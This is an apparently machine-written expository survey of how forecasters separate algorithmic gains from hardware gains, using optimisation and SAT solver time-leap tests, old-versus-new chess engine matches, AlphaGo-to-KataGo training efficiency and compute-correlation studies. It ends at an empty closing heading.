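# Better code versus better hardware as sources of machine learning performance in narrow domains and in general systems

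## The claim and how gains from code are separated from gains from hardware

Artificial intelligence systems improve through better code and better hardware. Forecasters try to separate the two because they are limited by different things. A better training method can spread between laboratories through a research paper, while a new kind of chip takes years to design and needs a factory to make it. One claim in AI forecasting is that better algorithms alone bring large gains in narrow applications, such as playing Go or forecasting the weather, but that broad intelligence will require new hardware that uses more complex devices and integrates information across a whole system.

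The two parts of the claim come from different people. The case for code comes largely from computer scientists who measured software over decades. In *Progress in Mathematical Programming Solvers from 2001 to 2020*, Koch, Berthold and colleagues (2022) studied programs that solve planning problems. They concluded that faster machines mostly save time on problems that can already be solved, and that solving many new ones requires better algorithms. Other measurements are more modest. In *Modeling Progress in AI*, Brundage (2015) cites a 2013 survey by Grace of several fields of computing, in which algorithms contributed about 50 to 100% as much to performance as hardware did.

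Brundage recorded a "common claim" of the time that the sub-fields of AI were advancing quickly while generally intelligent, integrated systems were not. That claim does not concern hardware. The hardware argument comes from engineers, among them Jeffrey Shainline of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. *Optoelectronic Intelligence* (Shainline, 2020) proposes machines for general intelligence that communicate by light and compute with superconducting circuits. A proposal of this kind gives reasons to build such a machine, but the stronger claim that general intelligence requires one needs separate evidence.

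In the hardware argument, information integration means combining results from many parts of a system into one joint result, which depends on how well the parts are connected. Device complexity means how much a single hardware element can do, for example whether it can adapt, remember and respond on several time scales.

Each part of the claim implies a prediction. If the part about code is right, successive generations of a narrow program should show large gains when run on the same machine. If the part about hardware is right, a general-purpose model (one trained model that people use for many unrelated kinds of task) should gain little breadth on conventional chips, however good its code becomes and however many of those chips its developers buy. The predictions are independent. If better code greatly improved both Go programs and general-purpose models, for example, the first prediction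 would hold and the second would fail.

### Four inputs

The contrast between code and hardware is too simple, because a developer can change at least four things: the code, the quality of the chips, the number of chips, and the data.

Algorithmic progress is an improvement in code or training method that gives the same performance with less compute, or better performance with the same compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Hardware progress means faster, cheaper or better connected chips. Buying more of the same chips gives a company more compute, but it isn't hardware progress.

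The difference between better chips and more chips is large. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, estimate that training compute for language models has grown around a million-fold since 2014. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, gives a factor of only 32 over ten years, as Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. If AI chips had improved at just that pace, the remaining factor of some 30,000 would have come from buying more chips and training for longer. A forecaster who counts the whole million-fold increase as hardware progress will credit chip design with growth that came from larger purchases and longer training runs. This error matters most for the claim about breadth, which requires new kinds of machine and not just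 more of the existing kind.

Data also complicates the separation, because the compute figure partly accounts for its quantity but not for its quality. The compute for training a language model is roughly six times the number of its parameters (its adjustable numbers) multiplied by the number of words or word fragments it trains on. A developer who trains on cleaner text may reach the same result with fewer operations, and an observer who sees only the operations and the result will record an improvement in code.

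Software and hardware also affect each other, in several ways that Brundage describes. New software can make a larger machine useful by spreading a job over many processors. Faster machines let researchers try more ideas in a given time, so they find better algorithms sooner, and any tally will count those algorithms as gains from code. Koch and colleagues show that gains from hardware can also depend on code. A higher clock speed helps an old program unchanged, but new processor instructions help only after a programmer recompiles the program, and extra processor cores bring almost nothing until someone redesigns the algorithm to use them. Dividing the credit therefore requires deciding how to count gains that needed both.

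### Compute-equivalent gain

Researchers usually compare two methods by how much compute each needs to reach the same performance. If an older method A reaches a certain performance with compute C, and a newer method A′ reaches it with compute C/f(C), then f(C) is the compute-equivalent gain of A′ over A. For example, if A needs 8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to reach some accuracy and A′ needs 2 × 10¹⁸, the older method needs four times as much compute, so the gain at that point is 4.

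This notation comes from Gundlach and colleagues, who write the gain as a function of C because the gain can depend on scale. For some changes in method, f is the same at every scale, so one number describes it. For others, known as scale-dependent improvements, the gain varies with the compute used, so a gain measured on a small model may not hold for a large one.

The choice of performance level affects the estimated gain from code as much as the choice of scale does. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) explain in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* that an early method can reach an easy target with a little more compute, so the newer method looks only slightly better. The early method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a hard target, and nearly all the progress then appears to come from algorithms. For image recognition, they found that the choice of target could change the estimated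 pace of algorithmic progress by around a factor of ten. If the older method stops improving before it reaches the target, the gain has no finite value because no amount of compute would let it match the new method.

Compute-equivalent gains are also of limited use for testing the claim about breadth, because they require scoring both methods on the same scale of performance. Accuracy on a fixed set of images is one such scale, but there is no agreed scale for breadth. Brundage noted in 2015 that it was not obvious how to relate progress in the sub-fields of AI to progress in general intelligence, even though some benchmarks for general intelligence were available. Anyone testing this part of the claim first has to decide which tasks count and how different they must be from each other.

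### Swapping old and new programs and machines

The most direct way to separate gains from code from gains from hardware is a time-leap test, which runs old programs on new machines and new programs on old machines to see which pairing does better. The clearest examples come from solvers, programs that search for the answer to a precisely stated mathematical problem. Solvers are among the few programs for which researchers could still find both the software and the machines of twenty years earlier. They illustrate the method, but their history is not evidence about the pace of machine learning, because they are not trained on data.

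Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers for two kinds of problem, linear programs and mixed-integer programs. In a linear program, the goal is to find the best value of some quantity, such as the lowest cost, when the quantity and all the constraints are linear. A mixed-integer program also requires some variables to be whole numbers, such as the number of lorries a firm sends out, which makes it far harder to solve. For each test problem, they compared the fastest of three commercial solvers from 2000 to 2003 with the fastest solver from 2017 to 2020. Both generations ran on the same modern desktop computer, so the difference in speed came from the software. On problems that both generations could solve within 24 hours, the new solvers were on average about 9 times faster for linear programs and about 50 times faster for mixed-integer programs.

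The reverse experiment, running the new solvers on an old computer, failed because they use instructions that a 2001 processor lacks. The team therefore compared the machines using an old solver that runs on both. On 33 linear programs, it was 21 times faster on the modern computer than on an 870-megahertz Pentium III, with speedups ranging from 16 to nearly 47 times. The team also tested a routine for network problems that had barely changed between the 2000 and 2019 versions of one product. It ran about 20 times faster on the new machine, or about 10 times faster when other work kept the machine busy. With a hardware factor of 20, the total speedup was 20 × 9 = 180 times for linear programs and 20 × 50 = 1,000 times for mixed-integer programs, where 9 and 50 are the gains from software.

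If credit for the thousandfold gain is divided by seconds saved, code's share depends on whether the new code or the new machine arrives first. Suppose a mixed-integer program once took 1,000 seconds. If the new machine arrives first, it cuts the time to 50 seconds, and the new code then cuts it to 1 second. Hardware has saved 950 of the 999 seconds, or about 95%. If the new code arrives first, it cuts the time to 20 seconds, and the new machine saves only 19 of the 999 seconds, or about 2%.

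Logarithms remove the problem because they turn factors that multiply into amounts that add. The logarithmic share of code is the logarithm of the code factor divided by the logarithm of the total factor. This is log 9 / log 180, or about 42%, for linear programs and log 50 / log 1,000, or about 57%, for mixed-integer programs. By this measure, code and machines contributed about equally over the twenty years, with machines contributing slightly more for the easier problems and code for the harder ones.

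These percentages are less certain than they look. Of the 240 problems in the most recent mixed-integer benchmark, the old solvers could not finish 149 within a day even on the modern computer. The new ones solved them in 104 seconds on average. The factor of 50 excludes all 149. Koch and colleagues also calculated the speed-up with these problems included, using the time limit in place of the unknown running time. A one-hour limit gives a speed-up of 37, and a 24-hour limit gives 335. With the hardware speed-up still at 20, the share of code rises from about 55% to about 66% only because the time limit is longer. This is again the difficulty of the hard target, and Koch and colleagues sensibly report the unsolved problems separately from the average.

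The gains also varied widely around these averages. Mixed-integer solvers repeatedly split a problem into smaller ones until they can rule out all but the best answer. One test problem took the old solver on the Pentium III more than 32 hours and 28,354 such pieces. The new solver on the new machine needed one piece and under three seconds. That is more than 43,000 times faster, and the machine accounts for perhaps a factor of 20. On another problem the total speedup was 33 times, and the old and new solvers took about the same time on the same computer. Only 14 problems took the old solvers between two hours and a day, the range in which more speed would have made the old code practical. This is the study's best support for the view that algorithms determine what a narrow program can do at all.

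The factor of 50 attributed to code includes some gains from hardware, because the new solvers could use eight processor cores at once while the old ones mostly used one. The hardware factor of 20 leaves out those extra cores because the old program used to measure it could not use them. Developers had also tuned the newer solvers on the benchmark problems for years, which makes the recent software look better. Commercial interest is another reason for caution, since Fair Isaac, which makes one of the solvers compared, is among the study's affiliations. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, raised the same concern about an earlier record of progress in linear programming, because the head of a solver company had designed the benchmark and had an incentive to show large gains.

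*A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested old and new solvers on both old and new hardware. SAT solvers decide whether a logical formula can be satisfied, meaning that some choice of true and false for its variables makes it true. The study ran three solvers from 1996 to 2003 and three from 2016 to 2019 on both a 467-megahertz Pentium III from 1999 and a server from 2019. Each solver had up to 900 seconds for each of 200 test formulas. The pooled score for each group of three solvers counts the formulas that at least one of them solved.

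| Formulas solved, of 200 | Machine from 1999 | Machine from 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Old solvers, individually | 37, 48 and 73 | 71, 76 and 93 |
| Old solvers, pooled | 87 | 124 |
| New solvers, individually | 77, 98 and 106 | 188, 190 and 195 |
| New solvers, pooled | 124 | 198 |

New solvers on the old machine and old solvers on the new machine both had a pooled score of 124. When solvers were compared individually, the new ones on the old machine did somewhat better. Fichte and colleagues concluded that algorithms had mattered at least as much as hardware.

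In the table, new code alone adds 37 formulas to the starting 87, and a new machine alone also adds 37. Together they add 111. The extra 37, a third of the total gain, can't be credited to either one alone because it appears only when modern code runs on a modern machine. A common convention for dividing such a surplus is the Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, which averages what each improvement adds over every order in which the improvements could have arrived. It gives code and hardware half the credit each for the pooled scores, and gives code about 55% for the average scores of individual solvers.

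Results for individual solvers were less regular than for the pool. Grasp, the oldest, solved 73 formulas on the Pentium III and 76 on a server twenty years newer, while siege, another old solver, went from 37 to 93. The winner of a 2019 competition solved only 77 on the Pentium III, fewer than siege solved on the new server. Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation but suspected, among other things, that the winner's developers had tuned it closely to modern processors. That tuning would matter because a time-leap test runs new programs on old machines their developers never had in mind.

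The choice of formulas also shaped the result. The team rejected one older set because modern solvers found it too easy, and passed over recent competition problems partly because many would not fit on the old machine, which left formulas on which both sides could compete. Every run was limited to 512 megabytes of memory, typical of machines from around 2002, so the test could not measure what a modern machine gains from having far more. Both machines ran modern operating systems and compilers, so improvements in that software do not count for either side.

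### Removing parts, and counting what is left over

A complete swap is seldom practical in machine learning. A computer from 1999 could not train a modern neural network in a reasonable time, and an old training method given modern compute usually needs more data and retuning before the comparison is fair. Researchers mostly rely on two other approaches.

One method is ablation, which replaces a single component of a modern system with its older counterpart and measures how much more compute the system then needs to reach the same result. Gundlach and colleagues did this with a small transformer, the type of neural network that has dominated language modelling since 2017. Most of the individual changes they tried reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. A newer activation function, the formula that each unit applies to its input, reduced it by a factor of 1.17, and a newer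 way of encoding the position of words reduced it by a factor of 1.44.

Multiplying the gains from individual changes can overstate their combined effect. The individual gains over an LSTM, the kind of network that transformers replaced, multiplied to 21.7 times, but the team measured a gain of 7.9 times when it compared the two complete systems. For changes made to the transformer since 2017, the predicted gain was 3.55 times and the measured gain was 1.33 times. The team compares this to testing a Model T engine in a modern car. The car would probably run worse than the original Model T because the engine does not suit the other parts, so the test would overrate the modern engine. The measured gains for complete systems also depend on the method of comparison. Comparing individual training runs instead of fitted trends changes the 7.9 to 5.9 and the 1.33 to 2.7.

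Ablation can also understate a component's contribution. Koch and colleagues observe that when an experimenter switches off one component of an optimisation solver, the others often take over part of its work. An ablation also covers only what researchers choose to remove. Gundlach and colleagues, for instance, removed no data improvements because the usual measure of a language model's error can't be compared across datasets. And since researchers can run many ablations only on small models, they may miss gains that appear at larger scale.

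The other approach leaves the systems alone and looks for a residual in the historical record. It starts from a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its compute, size and training data. Ho and colleagues used this one:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the error in predicting the next piece of text, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training data. E is the error that would remain with an infinitely large model and unlimited data, and A, B, α and β are constants that the researchers estimate. The formula has no place for better code, so they added one. They replaced N and D with "effective" quantities that grow each year at a steady rate even when the real ones stay the same:

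N_eff = N · exp(a(Y − Y₀)) and D_eff = D · exp(b(Y − Y₀))

where Y is the year of publication, Y₀ is a reference year, and a and b are rates to estimate. They then fitted the whole expression to about 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. If a model from 2020 predicts text better than a model from 2015 with the same size and the same amount of data, the fit puts the difference down to the passing of time, and the researchers interpret time as algorithmic progress. Because compute is proportional to N times D, the rates of growth in effective size and effective data add up to a rate of growth in effective compute.

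The method needs no old machines or retraining, and it covers the whole field, including tricks that nobody would have thought to ablate. However, it combines everything that changed over time into one term. That term includes better data as well as better code, and Ho and colleagues state that their model cannot separate the two. It would also include any gradual shift towards more favourable ways of scoring models, although the team judged the measured gains too large for this to explain them. The method also cannot reliably identify which innovation produced the gains.

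The result also depends on the form of the equation. Ho and colleagues compared around 90 versions and chose one that predicted the performance of held-out models well, but a version can predict well and still divide the gains wrongly between algorithms and compute. Across the ten best versions, the estimated time for algorithms to halve the compute requirement had a 95% interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months. The interval is wide partly because developers tended to adopt new methods and larger budgets together, so the historical record has few pairs of models that differ in only one of the two. A time-leap test is designed to create such pairs.

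## Chess and Go programs

Chess and Go are good first tests of the part of the claim about code, because their rules stay fixed and programmers have recorded playing strength for decades. A program for either game searches by looking ahead through possible sequences of moves, and evaluates positions by estimating which player is better placed. A faster machine lets the same program search further in the same time, while better code can improve both the search and the evaluation.

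An Elo rating is a numerical estimate of a player's strength, based on game results. A player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of about 64%, counting a draw as half a win, and a player rated 400 points above has an expected score of about 91%.

### Grace's estimate

*Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace's 2013 survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the source of the estimate that Brundage cited. It estimated that gains from algorithms were 50 to 100% as large as gains from hardware. By that estimate, algorithms contributed between a third and a half of the combined gains.

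For games, she reached this result mostly by estimating how much of the total rise in strength faster machines would have produced by themselves, and crediting the rest to software. The total for chess, around 50 Elo points a year over four decades, was fairly easy to establish, but it was much harder to estimate how much strength faster machines added.

In the 1970s, Ken Thompson had copies of his chess program Belle play each other while searching to different depths. Each extra level of search added about 200 rating points between 1,400 and 2,000, and fewer above that. By a standard estimate, searching one level deeper requires a machine six times as fast, so a gain of 200 points per level works out to about 77 points for each doubling of speed.

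In 2008 the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which publishes a rating list for chess programs, doubled the processor speed of its test machines, quadrupled the number of cores and moved to a 64-bit operating system. Ratings rose by 120 points on average. Grace used a different rating list to estimate the effect of the extra cores and the operating system, which left 0 to 30 points for the doubling in speed. Chess programmers on internet forums usually estimate that doubling the speed adds 60 points.

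These differences greatly change the share of progress credited to hardware. If processor speed doubled every two years, then at 77 points per doubling, hardware would account for about 38 of the 50 points gained each year, or roughly three-quarters. At 30 points per doubling it would account for 15, or less than a third, and at 0 it would account for none. Grace called the chess estimates very noisy and said only that they were consistent with hardware producing about half of the progress.

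Grace also rejected as implausible an earlier book's estimate that hardware had added 200 points for every extra level the best programs searched between 1978 and 1989, which would have left almost no room for better software. She did so partly because a later program, Rybka, had gained about 200 points between two versions on equivalent hardware. But nearly all the software progress she could see after 2006 came in one jump, so Rybka's gain was weak evidence about the 1980s.

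The estimate for Go required even more judgment. Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. A stone is a unit of handicap, equal to one extra piece that the weaker player places on the board before the game starts. In tests of the programs Pachi and MoGo, doubling the number of playouts, the simulated games used to judge a move, added around 100 Elo points in the middle of the range and less further up. Grace concluded that hardware was again responsible for about half of the improvement, but her yearly total was in stones and the hardware effect was in Elo points. The programs had also played on whatever machines their owners chose, and many of the early figures were recollections by members of the computer Go community.

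Grace described her paper as "a collection of first glances" and warned that fields with good records of progress may be the ones that progressed fastest. AI Impacts' *Trends in algorithmic progress* repeats her estimate "with low confidence" and notes that nobody has updated it for developments since 2013. The number itself deserves little weight, although forecasters have often quoted it. Grace suggested improving on it by finding historical programs and running them on modern hardware.

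### Old and new chess engines on unequal machines

Several people later did this with chess engines, the parts of chess programs that choose the moves. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke (2020) asked how well a modern engine would have played on old machines. A hardware overhang exists when machines are already good enough for a task but nobody has yet written code that makes full use of them.

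Hippke compared Stockfish 8, a free engine from 2016 that evaluates positions using hand-written rules, with Deep Blue, the IBM supercomputer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 with 30 processors and 480 custom chess chips. Hippke reduced the number of positions Stockfish 8 could examine for each move. The result suggested that Stockfish 8 would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary desktop computer from 1994.

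*A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (Hippke, 2021) repeated the test with more careful measurements of old processors and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the engines of their own time reached that level only around 2006, so better code was worth about ten years of hardware progress. The 1997 date is still rough, and the lead from code may have been longer. By the post's own figures, a 75-megahertz Pentium from 1995 could examine about 140,000 positions in the 22.5 seconds per move that the ratings assume, which gave Stockfish 8 a rating of about 2,980, already above Kasparov's.

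The second test also measured how much strength Stockfish lost each time its compute halved. Taking every fourth step from that list gives cuts by a factor of 16:

| Positions examined per move | Rating of Stockfish 8 | Points lost to the 16-fold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 17,476,000 | 3,302 | – |
| 1,092,000 | 3,205 | 97 |
| 68,000 | 2,802 | 403 |
| 4,300 | 1,903 | 899 |

A 16-fold change in hardware shifts the rating by 97 Elo points at the top of this table and by 899 at the bottom. The number of Elo points per doubling therefore varies, which helps explain why Grace's sources disagreed. It also means that the share of a rating gain credited to hardware depends on how strong the engine already was.

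The experiment has some limits. Hippke kept the memory constant, although a 1990s machine would have had much less. Matches between versions of one engine also exaggerate differences in strength. Two versions of Stockfish were 631 points apart when they played each other, but only 379 points apart on a list that included many other engines.

In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, the AI safety researcher Christiano (2021) pointed out that a new engine is better partly because it is better at chess and partly because its programmers wrote it for the bigger computers of their day. He therefore divided progress into three factors: better software, bigger computers, and software better adapted to bigger computers. He offered a prize of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate them.

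Christiano proposed an experiment with two matches. In the first, the old engine runs on the old machine, and the experimenter measures how little compute the new engine needs to equal it. In the second, the new engine runs on the new machine, and the experimenter measures how much compute the old engine needs to catch up. In his hypothetical result, the new engine needs 1% of the old hardware to win, while the old engine would need 10,000 times the new hardware. The compute-equivalent gain would be 100 at the old level of play and 10,000 at the new one. He reasoned that the gain of 100 is absolute improvement at the task the old engine was built for, and that the further factor of 100 reflects adaptation to larger machines.

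Even the smaller figure might understate what software research can do, because programmers stop improving chess engines for small computers once nobody uses those computers. This fits Hippke's explanation, in the comments on the 2021 test, of how engines are developed. Developers try out changes in very fast games, at a few million positions per move, and use longer games to tune for championships. Nobody optimises an engine for a few thousand positions per move, so the ratings at the bottom of the table are a by-product of tuning for larger searches.

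Experiments soon supplied part of what Christiano wanted. In one, Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much compute to equal Stockfish 13, from 2021. Stockfish 13 could equal Stockfish 3 with about 1/27 as much compute, though this estimate came from only ten games. The two ratios are similar, so adaptation to bigger computers seems to have contributed little to Stockfish's improvement over those eight years.

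A good desktop processor became about eight times faster at running Stockfish over the same period. Code therefore contributed a factor of 32 and hardware a factor of 8, or five doublings against three. On the logarithmic measure from the previous section, code produced about 62% of the gain, somewhat above the 42 to 57% that Koch and colleagues' figures give for optimisation solvers over twenty years. The games were all very short, at 30 seconds or less, and both engines came from one project.

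A longer comparison set Stockfish 13 against Rebel 6, a leading engine of the mid-1990s. On a modern machine, Rebel examining 16 million positions per move played about as well as Stockfish examining 20,000, an 800-fold gain. When both engines ran at full modern speed, Rebel drew 18 of 1,911 games and won none, which put it about 941 Elo points behind. Nobody measured how much compute Rebel would need to close that gap. Extra search helps less as an engine gets stronger, so the amount might be enormous, and the compute-equivalent gain at modern strength might not be finite.

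Rebel's rating rose by an estimated 274 points when the program moved from a 1994 Pentium to the modern machine, which had about 200 times the compute. The gap between Rebel on the old computer and Stockfish on the new one was 1,215 points, so hardware accounts for 23% and code for 77%. These shares assume that the new hardware arrived before the new software. As with the solvers in the previous section, the opposite order could give a different division. The ratings came from separate lists, and the match result had a margin of 63 points either way.

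These experiments support the prediction that successive generations of a narrow program show large gains on the same machine. Their evidence is better than Grace's because it comes from running the programs rather than attributing to software whatever gains hardware did not explain. Chess may still be unusual. One commenter on Christiano's post argued that computer chess advanced for most of its history by accumulating small, chess-specific tricks, and that fields with sudden breakthroughs might look very different.

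### A neural network on ordinary processors

Neural networks brought chess closer to such a breakthrough, but the first strong ones ran poorly on old computers. In Hippke's first test, Leela Chess Zero, an engine that evaluates positions with a large neural network, needed about twice the compute of Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3,000. It also lost strength faster on slower machines, and an old computer might not run it at all, depending on the network's size. The gain from this kind of code depended on graphics processors (GPUs), chips that perform many similar calculations at once.

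Stockfish began using NNUE, an efficiently updatable neural network, in 2020. The programmer Yu Nasu had invented the design two years earlier for shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. The network is small, and the design exploits the fact that one move changes little on the board.

Each input of the original Stockfish network represents a piece on a particular square, combined with the square of the king. There are tens of thousands of possible inputs, but only a few dozen are active in any position. The first layer has a list of numbers for each input and adds up the lists for the active ones. When a knight moves, the engine updates this sum by subtracting the list for the knight's old square and adding the list for its new one. A king move requires a fuller recalculation. The remaining layers are small and use whole-number arithmetic, which an ordinary processor can do on many values at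 once.

The network took longer to evaluate a position than the handwritten formula did, so Stockfish searched fewer positions per second. It still gained about 90 Elo points in the developers' own tests, because each evaluation was more accurate. Both versions had the same thinking time on the same kind of machine, so this was algorithmic progress by the definition used here. The gain also relied on processor instructions that 1990s computers did not have.

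Stockfish 16.1 removed the handwritten evaluation entirely and added a second, smaller network for positions that need only a quick judgment. The Stockfish project later reported that a user who upgraded from version 14 (2021) to version 17 (2024) could analyse games at least six times faster at roughly the same quality. A compute-equivalent gain of 6 over about three years is a doubling every 15 months or so, though the sixfold figure comes from the developers and applies to one level of quality.

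### From AlphaGo to KataGo

Go was harder for programs than chess because it has more legal moves in a typical position and nobody had found a good evaluation formula for it. The best programs in Grace's survey used Monte Carlo tree search, which judges a move by playing out many simulated games and counting the wins. DeepMind's AlphaGo kept the tree search and added neural networks.

*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo worked. A policy network learned to suggest promising moves by training on about 30 million positions from human games, then improved by playing against itself. A value network learned from self-play games to estimate who would win from a given position. The search used the policy network to choose which moves to examine, and judged the resulting positions by combining the value network's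 estimates with the results of games quickly simulated to the end.

The distributed version of AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in 2015, running on 1,202 ordinary processors and 176 GPUs. DeepMind also tested AlphaGo on a single machine with 48 processors and 8 GPUs, where it was rated 2,890. The cluster, with 22 times as many GPUs, was rated 3,140, or 250 points higher. Crazy Stone, the strongest earlier program in the same tests, was rated 1,929, which is 961 points below AlphaGo on one machine. Part of that gap came from GPUs, which Crazy Stone did not use and only the new method could exploit.

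The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, in 2016 ran on 48 tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that Google had designed for neural networks. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) introduced AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, which needed only 4 TPUs and used no human games. The program began with random play, using its network to guide a search that usually found better moves than the network alone would have chosen. The network then trained to predict those moves and the winner of each game, which made the next round of searches stronger.

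AlphaGo Zero also merged the policy and value networks into one and abandoned playouts. It adopted a residual network, which lets information skip over layers and makes deep networks easier to train. DeepMind tested the two changes to the network separately and found that each added around 600 Elo points. After three days of training and 4.9 million games of self-play, AlphaGo Zero beat the Lee Sedol version 100–0 with a twelfth as many TPUs. That result is hard to attribute to better chips or to more chips during play.

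AlphaZero applied a more general version of the method to chess, shogi and Go. In *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) reported that AlphaZero won 155 games, lost 6 and drew the rest in a 1,000-game match against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second and Stockfish about 60 million. This thousandfold difference shows how selective the search had become, but it overstates the reduction in compute because AlphaZero evaluated each position with a large network running on 4 TPUs.

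| System | Chips in play | Training |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, Fan Hui version | 1,202 processors and 176 GPUs | Human games, then self-play; 50 GPUs for about four weeks |
| AlphaGo, Lee Sedol version | 48 TPUs | Human games and self-play, over several months |
| AlphaGo Zero | 4 TPUs | 4.9 million games of self-play in three days |
| AlphaZero | 4 TPUs | 5,000 TPUs to play the games and 16 newer ones to train the network; 9 hours for chess, 13 days for Go |

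The number of chips used in play fell sharply, while the number used in training rose to thousands. The best evidence on whether training needed so many is KataGo, a free Go program by David Wu that learns by self-play in the same general way as AlphaZero. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, Wu (2019) reported that KataGo overtook ELF OpenGo, Facebook's replication of AlphaZero, after 19 days on an average of 26 to 27 GPUs, or about 1.4 GPU-years. ELF had used 2,000 GPUs of the same model for about two weeks, or more than 70 GPU-years. The compute-equivalent gain in training was around 50.

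Wu then ran shorter training runs with one technique removed at a time. Each factor below is the extra compute that KataGo needed without the technique:

| Technique | What it does | Factor |
|---|---|---|
| Varying the search effort | Plays most moves of self-play after a quick search and saves full searches for a random minority | 1.37 |
| Forced exploration | Makes the search try moves that the network may underrate, then removes the forced tries from the training data | 1.25 |
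| Global pooling | Lets the network combine information from the whole board | 1.60 |
| Predicting the reply | Trains the network to predict the opponent's next move as well | 1.30 |
| Predicting territory and score | Trains the network to predict who will own each point and by how much the winner will win | 1.65 |
| Go-specific inputs | Gives the network facts about the position that Go players find useful | 1.55 |

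The factors multiply to 9.1. The techniques in the first four rows, which could apply to many games, account for a factor of 3.6, and the two that use knowledge of Go account for a factor of 2.6. No single idea was responsible for the gain. The product is well short of 50, so a further factor of about 5 must come from something outside these ablations, such as other settings or effects that appear only in longer runs. As with the language model ablations in the previous section, multiplying the individual factors only approximates the effect of removing everything at once.

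### Whether expensive training paid for cheap play

A critic could accept these numbers and still deny that better code was the cause, arguing that the engines need little compute to play only because their developers used enormous amounts beforehand, and the network stores the result. A commenter on Christiano's post made a related argument about Go, saying that the search methods were already old and that the large gain in strength came mainly from new hardware that had made neural networks practical. The commenter also reported, without giving a source, that KataGo on one processor core, with almost no search, reached a strong amateur rank that older programs could not match even on large clusters.

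Measuring only the hardware AlphaZero used in play would credit its code with a saving that came largely from computation done earlier, in training. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate its self-play games and 4 to play matches. Nine hours of self-play for chess therefore took 45,000 TPU-hours. A match game in which AlphaZero thinks for three hours takes 12 TPU-hours, so the self-play used as much TPU time as 3,750 such games.

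KataGo is strong evidence against the view that strong play requires vast amounts of self-play computation, because it reduced the computation needed for training by a factor of about 50 on the same model of chip. However, Wu began with methods that DeepMind and Facebook had already made to work on their own large clusters, and KataGo's total leaves out some of the computation used to learn what worked. KataGo also trained on modern GPUs, without which even 1.4 GPU-years of work would have taken far longer.

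The experiments with older chess engines avoid this problem more completely. Stockfish 3 and Stockfish 8 had no neural network, so training on self-play doesn't explain why Stockfish 8 could equal Kasparov on a machine from the 1990s. But their developers also used a great deal of compute to test proposed code changes by playing thousands of fast games. The Stockfish project still tests changes this way, on computers lent by volunteers. A programmer in 1995 could have run the finished code but could not easily have run the tests that showed which changes worked.

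Stockfish's current NNUE networks run on ordinary processors, but their strength still depends partly on better hardware, because they learned largely from positions that the Leela Chess Zero project generated with its own large network on volunteers' GPUs. Christiano anticipated this difficulty when he asked experimenters to leave out opening books, endgame tables and learned rules that had taken more compute to produce than the old engine's developers could have afforded.

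The objection therefore weakens the claim that better algorithms bring large gains without help from hardware. The code for both playing and training did improve greatly, and a narrow program can now reach a given strength with a small fraction of the compute its predecessors needed. But programmers found much of that code by running large experiments, which they could do because compute had become cheap. Brundage described this feedback from hardware to algorithms.

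### Computing power in five domains

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) seems to reach the opposite conclusion. The study gathered historical records of performance, and of the computing power used at the time, in five fields: chess and Go as indicators of progress in computing, and weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration as fields of economic importance.

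For each field they fitted a line relating performance to the logarithm of computing power, and then asked how much of the variation in performance the line accounted for:

| Field | Variation that computing power accounts for |
|---|---|
| Chess | 88% |
| Go | 49% |
| Weather forecasting | 73 to 94% |
| Protein folding | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | 85% |

Because the line uses the logarithm of computing power, each equal gain in performance requires multiplying the computing power by the same factor. In weather forecasting, according to MIT News, ten times as much computing power improved forecasts of the temperature three days ahead by about a third of a degree. Another third would require a hundred times the original computing power. This exponential pattern is the study's main finding, and the chess experiments broadly agree with it. For Stockfish 8 the returns diminished even faster,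 since each 16-fold increase in computing power added fewer points than the one before.

The percentages measure correlation, so the 88% figure for chess does not mean that computers produced 88% of the progress and programmers 12%. Computing power and software both improved over these decades, and any two quantities that rise steadily will correlate. If a chess program had gained half its strength from code and half from hardware, and both had grown at a constant rate, computing power would still account for nearly 100% of the variation.

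Economists often check whether a correlation reflects only a shared upward trend by comparing changes from one observation to the next instead of levels. If more computing power directly raises ratings, unusually large increases in power should come with unusually large rises in ratings. When Thompson and colleagues did this for chess, the share attributed to computing power fell from 88% to 3%. Most of the 88% therefore came from the shared upward trend, and the record cannot show how much of that trend was due to code. Computing power may still have been important, because small changes contain a lot of noise and programmers may take several years to exploit a new machine.

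The figure for protein folding rests on only five data points. A straight line can fit that few points closely by chance, and one more result could change the percentage a great deal. The weather and oil results come from longer efforts by large organisations, but forecasters and oil companies also improved their models as they bought larger computers, which makes the two effects hard to separate. MIT News described the study as a working paper.

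Its measure of computing power also does not distinguish better chips from more chips. AlphaGo had far more computing power on its cluster than on one machine, but the cluster's chips were no better. The study is good evidence that these fields have used exponentially more compute as they advanced. The matches between old and new engines are more informative about how much code and hardware each contributed to progress in chess, because the experimenter changed one factor and held the other fixed.

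### Engines in 2025 and 2026

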